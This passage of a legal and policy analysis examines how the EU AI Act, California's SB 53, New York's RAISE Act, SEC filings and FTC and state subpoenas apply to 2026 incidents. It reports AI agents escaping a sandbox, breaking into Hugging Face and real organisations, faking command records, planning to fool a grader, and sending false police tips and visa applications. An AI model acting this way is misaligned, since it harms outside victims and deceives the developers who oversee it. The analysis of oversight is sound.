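The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office the power to inspect a company's premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. However, this power covers only AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, and not the models they are built on. The premises must also be in the EU, so the power is unlikely to help much in obtaining training logs from a company in San Francisco.

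The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is the closest European equivalent to the permit suspension that preceded Cruise's corrected crash report. In urgent cases, the Commission can use this power as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds a likely infringement. Losing European customers is a serious threat to a developer, but the developer could still train the model and use it internally in the United States, and many of the incidents of 2026 arose during training or internal use.

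The duty to report already applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August. If the Commission tried to punish a failure to report that was over before then, the company would probably object that the penalty did not yet exist. An incorrect answer to an information request sent after 2 August is easier to punish, because the request creates a new duty to describe the incident correctly, even if the incident is older.

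### Deadlines, and what counts as serious

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
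| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, presumably because the drafters thought that an attack can spread while the company waits, and that it may take longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

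Each deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If its briefing counted as a report, OpenAI reported well within five days. Anthropic found its three breaches on 23 and 24 July and disclosed them publicly on 30 July, so it could have briefed the Commission just before or just after the deadline.

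The deadlines put no limit on the detection lag, which was at least six months for Anthropic's breach of January 2026.

A company also has to decide whether an event is a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cyberattacks, although the code sets a deadline for reporting them. The attack on Hugging Face therefore fits the code better than the Act, which helps explain why Fischer and Presta were unsure whether OpenAI had to report it.

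OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about the wiki incident, an even less obvious case. The Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a company has to be precise about the measures it will take. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training firm, argues that agents filling a dormant wiki with messages caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

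Hennis suggests two reasons a company might report more than it has to. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and the code includes a statement that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just told the public that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Both reasons are believable, but the second applies only to an incident the public already knows about.

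The Commission did not reveal when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came before Reuters wrote about the wiki. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks by then. If OpenAI reported it to the AI Office during those weeks, the system worked better than press coverage suggested, but if it waited until journalists had found the incident, the AI Office learned little that it could not have read in the news.

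The code also covers near misses, which Hennis points out are mentioned three times in the code and never in the Act. A signatory must take them into account when it identifies risks, updates its report on a model, and decides whether its safety policy still works. It does not have to notify the AI Office of each one separately, so the office has to ask if it wants to see them.

### What a wrong answer costs

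The amended Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) distinguishes two kinds of request for information about AI systems. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and it can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision.

Requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91 and have their own, higher fines. The maximum fine in each row is the higher of the two amounts.

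| Type of request | Must the company answer? | Answers that can bring a fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system | No | Incorrect or misleading | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Formal decision about an AI system | Yes | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Request about a general-purpose model | Yes | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading, or no answer | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

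A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €200 million for a wrong answer about its chatbot and up to €600 million for one about the underlying model. The Commission rarely needs to impose the maximum. In 2017 Facebook paid about 0.4% of its revenue when the limit was 1%, or about 40% of the maximum. The same proportion of a 3% limit would be 1.2% of turnover, or €240 million for this developer.

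The word "incomplete" matters because a reply can omit an important fact without stating anything false. Cruise's reply to a Californian data request, for example, was defensible word by word but did not mention the woman under the car. If a company answered a simple European request in this way, it could say that its answer was merely incomplete, and the AI Office would have to show that it was misleading. After a formal decision, the AI Office would only have to show the omission.

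It is slightly unclear how to classify the August 2026 requests. Mondaq ties the distinction between simple requests and formal decisions to AI systems, but these requests went to developers of models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to developers of both models and systems as legally binding, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine, with no exception for simple requests.

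Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has treated the requests as compulsory. Before the powers took effect, she said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The heading on the August questions therefore probably did not make them optional. A company that refused to answer might still cite the heading in court, and the AI Office could avoid that argument by choosing a different heading next time.

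The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Facebook kept its approval to buy WhatsApp after the Commission discovered the company's wrong answer, but an AI developer that gave a false answer could not count on keeping a favourable decision.

### From briefings in July to specific questions in November

On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, Commission officials said they were in direct and continuing contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. They said the companies had briefed them and would send more information. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

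The first formal requests went out in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The 24th was a Monday and the 29th a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely, unless the AI Office sent the requests in batches.

The European AI Office sent two sets of information requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a speech in which Virkkunen listed three topics for these requests: security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of; the use of outside experts to test models; and the monitoring of models once they are on the market.

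These are reasonable questions to ask after agents escaped over the summer. But they are mostly about safeguards and procedures, and a company could probably have answered them without describing any incidents. The question about monitoring also concerned models that customers already use, whereas the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed happened in their own tests.

In October, the Commission disclosed more about which companies it had asked for information. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa, quotes an interview in which Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies. On the same day, 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

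Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the article, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and the AI Office sent its formal requests because it judged the documents insufficient. Constantin notes that her own outlet had not verified this.

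On Friday 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which of them had occurred in Europe, and which models had behaved unexpectedly. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen disclosed this a few days later to a small group of journalists in Lisbon.

By then, 14 weeks had passed since the officials first spoke of a more formal follow-up, which is slow for such a basic question. But an earlier answer would have been out of date within weeks. Anthropic did not discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police until 28 September, so even a careful, honest list sent to the AI Office in early September would have left it out.

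An answer of this kind is correct only as of the day the company gives it, and only for the records the company has searched. The Commission would learn more if it also asked which records the company had searched, how, and up to what date. It could then recognise an incomplete search without waiting for the next disclosure.

### Why the Commission had no overall picture

In Lisbon, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, not only these two, sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

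The first problem could exist even if every company obeyed the law. Each incident report describes one event, and companies report only the events they consider serious. A regulator with ten such reports cannot tell whether there were ten incidents or a thousand, or whether the same weakness caused most of them. It needs a count of all incidents, including minor cases and near misses, but no one has to provide that unless asked.

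Her remark about the press is more awkward for the companies, but it does not prove that they broke the law. A company might have judged an incident too minor to report, not discovered it before a journalist did, or known about it and stayed silent. The Commission could distinguish these explanations by comparing the date of each press report with the date the company's staff first recorded the incident, but it would have to request the second date from the company.

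A company that does not know what its agents have done cannot immediately answer an information request about them, but the request can make it investigate. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review its old training runs, and a formal question with a possible fine could prompt a similar search.

The answers will depend heavily on what the AI Office counts as an incident. Anthropic could report only its four serious breaches, or also include lesser cases such as the visa applications. Unless the questions define "incident", the two companies could send totals that aren't comparable.

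The question about Europe also needs to define what connects an incident to Europe. An agent might run on a server in the United States, pass through a hijacked machine in a second country and steal data from a company in a third. The AI Office might care about the location of the victim, the location of the server or the nationality of the people whose data the agent took, and the companies could give a different number for each. The AI Office also asked for the overall number, so it should get a broader answer than the one Anthropic gave in Sydney.

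The AI Office then has to check the answers. Pisonero Hernández reports that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. Anthropic's second search covered 481 million transcripts, or about 12 million for each of those 40 people. Under the amended Act, the Office is to have "adequate resources", but its staff will never be able to read logs on that scale by hand, so it will have to rely on samples, its own automated tools, or the companies.

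In November the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests. Virkkunen said information requests always come first and that the Commission could also start investigations. This suggests the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings against either company, and that Euronews had used "investigating" in the everyday sense.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Commission would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents themselves before it could fine anyone over them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on an AI model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests.

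Their reading fits OpenAI's research model, which made up about 95% of the agents on the message board and which OpenAI never intended to release. The Act also places its duties on "providers", who by definition put a model on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that it is not the provider of an unreleased model and owes the AI Office no report on it. Lawmakers included the exemption because they did not want researchers to have to satisfy a product regulator before every experiment.

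The argument is much less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exemption covers only what a developer does before release, and OpenAI sells that model. Roughly 60 of the 1,200 agents were running on it. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, which customers cannot buy. If a court rejected that reply but accepted the argument about the research model, the Act would apply to about one in 20 of the agents in the attack.

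The Commission can support a broader reading with Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treated a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and it expects developers to manage the risks from that point. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and a developer could argue that the duties apply to training only if it eventually releases the model.

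The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the two sides could also disagree about when this exception applies. Anthropic's tests on live websites may fall under it, because the company deliberately let its models use the real internet. OpenAI meant its sandbox to be closed, so its lawyers could argue that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission could answer that a developer whose sandbox leaks should not be in a better legal position than one that openly tests on the internet. The developer's argument seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since the exception appears to be meant for planned trials, though the Commission's is more attractive as policy.

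The outcome also affects the information requests, because an Article 91 request must serve to check compliance with the Act. A company that considers its tests exempt could therefore refuse to answer questions about them and leave the Court of Justice to decide. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the August requests. They may have cooperated because they want to sell their models in Europe, or because refusing would have looked bad after the summer's attacks.

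That cooperation does not settle the legal question. OpenAI reported both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident without a clear duty to, and it could stop reporting such cases if its lawyers advised it to. If the narrow reading is right, the AI Office could not legally require a developer to report a model's behaviour in closed tests until the developer released the model, and could never require a report on a research model that stayed inside the company.

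## Self-certification under US state laws, and what companies leave out

This argument about unreleased models mostly doesn't arise under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. SB 53 applies to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not the developer ever sells it, so it could cover a research model that the EU's Act leaves out. It is weaker in most other respects, because it relies mainly on self-certification and has no equivalent of the Commission's information requests. The law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones.

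### What a developer has to declare

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four kinds of document, two of which go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that prepares the state for disasters.

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, describing how the developer manages catastrophic risk | Reviewed at least once a year, with important changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
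| Report on each new model | By the day of release | Anyone |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Report of a "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it to other parts of government |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every developer of a model above the computing threshold must report incidents. Only "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must produce the framework and the internal-use summaries.

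"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

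The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company deals with the risk that a model gets round its oversight during internal use. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage these risks. The company therefore decides what to promise, but once a large developer has published its framework, the state can fine it for breaking its own rules.

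The internal-use summaries come closest to covering the behaviour that caused trouble in 2026, but a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and let the test continue. Unless somebody had assessed this as a catastrophic risk, an accurate summary could have left it out.

An incident report can also be very short. On Cal OES's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU's code must send updates at least every four weeks.

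On 10 August 2026 Kyla Guru, a manager at Anthropic, told Californian legislators that the company's models had broken into real organisations while "believing that they were still inside this evaluation exercise" (CalMatters' record of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A month later Anthropic backed away from the claim that the models had believed this. Guru had been repeating the company's published view, apparently in good faith, and the legislators had no transcripts to compare it with.

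### False statements, fines and the lack of checks

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so a false statement at a press briefing, like Cruise's, could violate it.

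A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. As under the EU's Act, an honest company that denied further incidents without searching its logs might therefore still be liable. But the statement would have to be about catastrophic risk or the framework, and a false explanation of how a model came to file visa applications would probably be about neither.

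The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, and the maximum penalty under the EU's Act would be 600 times as much. A court could find several violations in one episode, which would raise the total.

SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid a critical safety incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

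Supporters and critics disagree about how much checking the law provides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by many contributors from the Carnegie Endowment think tank and elsewhere, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

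The reading by ARI, an advocacy group, seems closer to the text of SB 53. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but gives it no power to demand the underlying logs or inspect a company. Before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Ziosi's report accepts part of the criticism, since it calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

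The whistleblower rules are probably the best check in the law. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general about a violation if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it occurred. These particular protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, which would exclude the staff of an outside testing firm such as Irregular.

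Outsiders can't be certain which models SB 53 covers. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October of that year that outside analysts thought a few models exceeded the computing threshold. They may have meant different thresholds, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so only the developer can settle the question. By 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the definitions, and consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets them.

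Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's breaches was not a frontier model. The law encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but does not require them to.

### Testing the definition against the July attack

Cal OES said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told legislators at the same hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local.

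An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four clauses.

| Clause, in brief | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody has reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Almost certainly not. Nobody died, and there is no report of damage near $1 billion |
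| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, for lack of an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The second clause shows how much depends on the size of the harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack with almost no human supervision and evaded their developer's control. The law lists both as ways a catastrophe might happen, but the attack didn't do enough damage to count as one.

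Cal OES's view is harder to assess under the fourth clause, which does not require anyone to have suffered harm. It has four parts.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the research model passed the computing threshold for a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, seems more likely to have passed it, but OpenAI would have to confirm this too.

**Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** The main evidence is the faked command records, along with the agents' plans to fool a grader. The clause covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, which seems to describe what the model was trying to do, whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI could still answer that the fakes were small tests and never affected its monitoring.

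The reporting duty excludes incidents during an evaluation only in the clause on deception, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that deception. Mission Local describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering incidents during any evaluation, which would rule out the July attack. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well agents could break into a given program, so the company probably could not use the exclusion to excuse agents that faked records of their own work.

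OpenAI's best defence is that the incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The agents were mostly looking for information about the grader, and stealing code is far less serious than killing 50 people. But hundreds of agents had cooperated to break into Hugging Face, and some had tampered with the evidence. A model that can do this might do the same to a hospital or a power company. Whether that makes the risk "materially" greater is a matter of judgement, and no court has yet said how much evidence it would need.

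So the official view is clearly right on three clauses and defensible on the fourth. But Snow gave it on 10 August, days before METR and Redwood discovered the faked records. In a statement Mission Local published in September, a Cal OES spokesperson said SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...", which is true but doesn't address the deception.

OpenAI had not taken a position either. Its representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, said that terms such as loss of control had technical and legal meanings, and that he could not yet classify the incident categorically. He offered to return to the question after the investigation. By the time of the hearing, 21 days had passed since OpenAI identified a connection between its agents and the attack. If the attack was a critical safety incident and the 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI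 should have reported it by 4 August. The law does not specify whether the period begins when a developer learns the facts or when it recognises that they fit the definition. A developer that takes longer to classify an event could therefore argue that it has more time to report it.

### How the definition became so narrow, and what other states did

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some types of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and adding the defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also made the risk assessments for internal use confidential.

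Narrowing the definition to require an injury makes little sense for detecting unexpected internal behaviour, because a regulator would want to hear about a loss of control before it hurts somebody. There was still a reasonable argument for it, since Cal OES is an emergency agency with little experience of AI, and a broad definition could have flooded it with reports of minor software faults. Opponents also worried about the burden on companies.

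Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in this claim, and nobody can test it, but SB 1047 would have required outside audits.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July attack would have been more likely to meet that test, which required neither an injury nor deception. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

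New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, requires a developer to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the concept of a critical safety incident. The duties in both states start in 2027.

New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but only for events that qualify. If these laws had applied to the Australian Medicare case, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August at the latest and California's on 27 August, well before OpenAI's email of 10 September. But the breach would probably not have triggered either deadline, because the agent hurt nobody and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

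OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law. It published its request on 22 August, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con* (2026). The post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own controls.

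This would address the slow detection behind most of the summer's delays. It would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" suggests that near misses would count. The false police tip and the visa applications would probably fall outside it, because the models submitted information rather than stealing it. The quoted passages also call for monitoring but do not mention reporting the findings to the state. Without a wider duty to report, better monitoring would mainly inform the developer.

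Engadget calls the request a reversal and says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill was not introduced until January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Engadget may have meant SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders did oppose. Diario TI adds that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to warn about the cost of fragmented regulation, without naming SB 53. Diario TI sees a change of emphasis, which seems fair.

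On 18 November California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. According to Varona (2026), they propose safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, to close a "gap" in federal oversight. Continuing oversight would be a significant change from SB 53, under which the state mostly waits for documents. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

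### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect and did not involve an incident. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability under the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place all the safeguards the framework requires for such a model.

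According to Fortune's report that month, the missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded, and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

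The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led a benchmark for long autonomous tasks. The two sides disagreed about both what the framework meant and what the model could do.

OpenAI's reading is possible, because a highly skilled model that loses track of its task after a few minutes is less likely to cause trouble on its own. It would therefore be reasonable to require extra safeguards only for a model that is both highly skilled and able to stay on task. But OpenAI explained this condition when it released the model, and a company that explains its rule just as the rule becomes inconvenient will attract suspicion. It could have clarified the framework first, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

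Good faith would not necessarily be a defence if OpenAI misread its own framework. SB 53 allows that defence for false statements, but it treats failure to follow the framework as a separate violation. A court would presumably still consider OpenAI's sincerity when deciding how severe the violation was.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have become public. In August Bauer-Kahan called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", which she would have been less likely to say if the state had resolved the case. Both the allegation and OpenAI's defence therefore remain unproven.

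To decide between them, an investigator would want the drafts of the framework, the results of the autonomy tests and any internal messages from before 5 February about the safeguards. If staff had always read the rule the way OpenAI does, the messages would support the company. If they had first treated the safeguards as compulsory and changed their minds shortly before the release, the Midas Project's case would be much stronger. The published documents can't show which happened.

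SB 53 gives company lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, because precise promises are easier to break and to enforce. A regulator that wrote the standards itself would avoid this problem, but it might choose the wrong standards because the field changes every few months.

### AI incidents missing from securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also make legally significant statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) compared these filings with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. Of the 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed US companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the following 12 months.

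| Strongest disclosure found in the filings | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence directly related to it, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. An investor would have found at most a loosely related warning in the other 194, and nothing in a further 22.

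194 + 22 = 216

That is 70% of the sample.

The result is fairly robust. Chincholikar and Chawla registered their method in advance, and a second person matched incidents to companies without seeing the first set of answers. When the researchers removed the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining 53 incidents still had no substantive disclosure. This check matters because four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the figures could have reflected the habits of a few legal departments. Among the 42 severe incidents, 95.2% had no substantive disclosure.

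These omissions do not show that anyone broke the law. The main test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important. A minor collision involving a Waymo robotaxi might matter a great deal to the person it hits but hardly affect the value of Waymo's owner, Alphabet. If the test works as intended, most incidents should be missing from the filings. The few substantive disclosures mostly concerned large costs and formal legal action. General Motors, for example, reported an impact of about $478 million in connection with Cruise.

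The study also reveals little about unexpected internal behaviour. The database contains only events that somebody made public, so an agent that misbehaved in a closed test would normally be in neither the database nor the filings. The researchers also excluded incidents at private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private during the period. The study does show that the filings, which regulators might have hoped to use, contain very little about single events.

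*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, including systematic model failures and major outages. This would make omissions easier to judge. But because the rule would be designed to protect investors, it might not require a developer to disclose a serious near miss that caused no financial loss.

### Scores for what companies publish

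Two other studies checked companies' public statements against a list of what they might have disclosed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023, using a detailed scheme that awarded points for publicly documented behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above 50%.

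The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The study measured what companies disclosed, so a zero means that outsiders had no evidence the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its models, since a careful security team might well refuse to describe its defences to potential thieves. The promise was voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not necessarily have broken a law.

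A high score needs the same caution. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. The scoring was never meant to predict such events, so the break-in doesn't discredit it. But a regulator should not treat a company's openness about its policies as evidence that the company knows what its models are doing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan and colleagues, is the third edition of a study that scores developers' transparency on 100 indicators, from their training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

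Part of the fall may come from changes in the test. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company could have published as much as the year before and still lost points. It also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, IBM's score suggests that a developer can publish nearly everything on the list, although a company with large consumer products may have more to lose by doing so.

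A missing indicator is even weaker evidence of a breach than a missing incident, because no single law requires companies to publish everything on the index. A company could fully meet SB 53's requirement to report on a new model and still score badly on the index, because the report needs only a few basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include some summaries of their risk assessments.

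## The Federal Trade Commission and California demand OpenAI's and Anthropic's records

Checking whether a company kept its published promises requires reading its internal records. Two US authorities tried to obtain such records in the autumn of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent compulsory demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. California subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it seven weeks later, alleging among other things that the company had handed over almost nothing useful.

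| Date (2026) | Authority | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records | A warning, not a court order |
| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI | A court can enforce it |
| 30 September | California | Subpoena to OpenAI | A court can enforce it |
| 9 October | White House Super Intelligence Force | Statement that reporting incidents is "not optional" | No stated procedure or penalty |
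| 14 October | FTC | Civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | A federal court can enforce them |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit against OpenAI | A court can order penalties, changes and access to records |

### How a compulsory demand works

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand without a judge's approval and without accusing the company of anything. It can ask for documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The demand has to describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, and it sets a deadline. In practice, the company's lawyers negotiate with FTC staff over whose emails to search, which months to cover and what to deliver first, so the records often arrive in batches.

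A company that thinks a demand is too broad can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it, normally within 20 days. The FTC publishes these petitions, which may deter companies that want to keep the investigation private. A company that refuses to answer faces no automatic fine. The FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and courts usually agree if the agency has authority over the subject and the request is reasonably specific and relevant. Defying the court's order is contempt. Knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer on a material point is a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases.

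California's attorney general has a similar power under state law. His office can issue an investigative subpoena on its own but needs a court to enforce it. Anyone who knowingly lies under oath in reply commits perjury.

Alabama has published its subpoena to OpenAI, which gives a good idea of what these demands contain. It grew out of the letter of 3 August, in which, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the attack on Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, covering every relevant document under OpenAI's control, including drafts. If OpenAI has destroyed a document, it must name the person responsible and give the date and reason. Whoever compiles the response must sign an affidavit of compliance. OpenAI must also send new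 material as it finds it, which matters because developers keep discovering old incidents.

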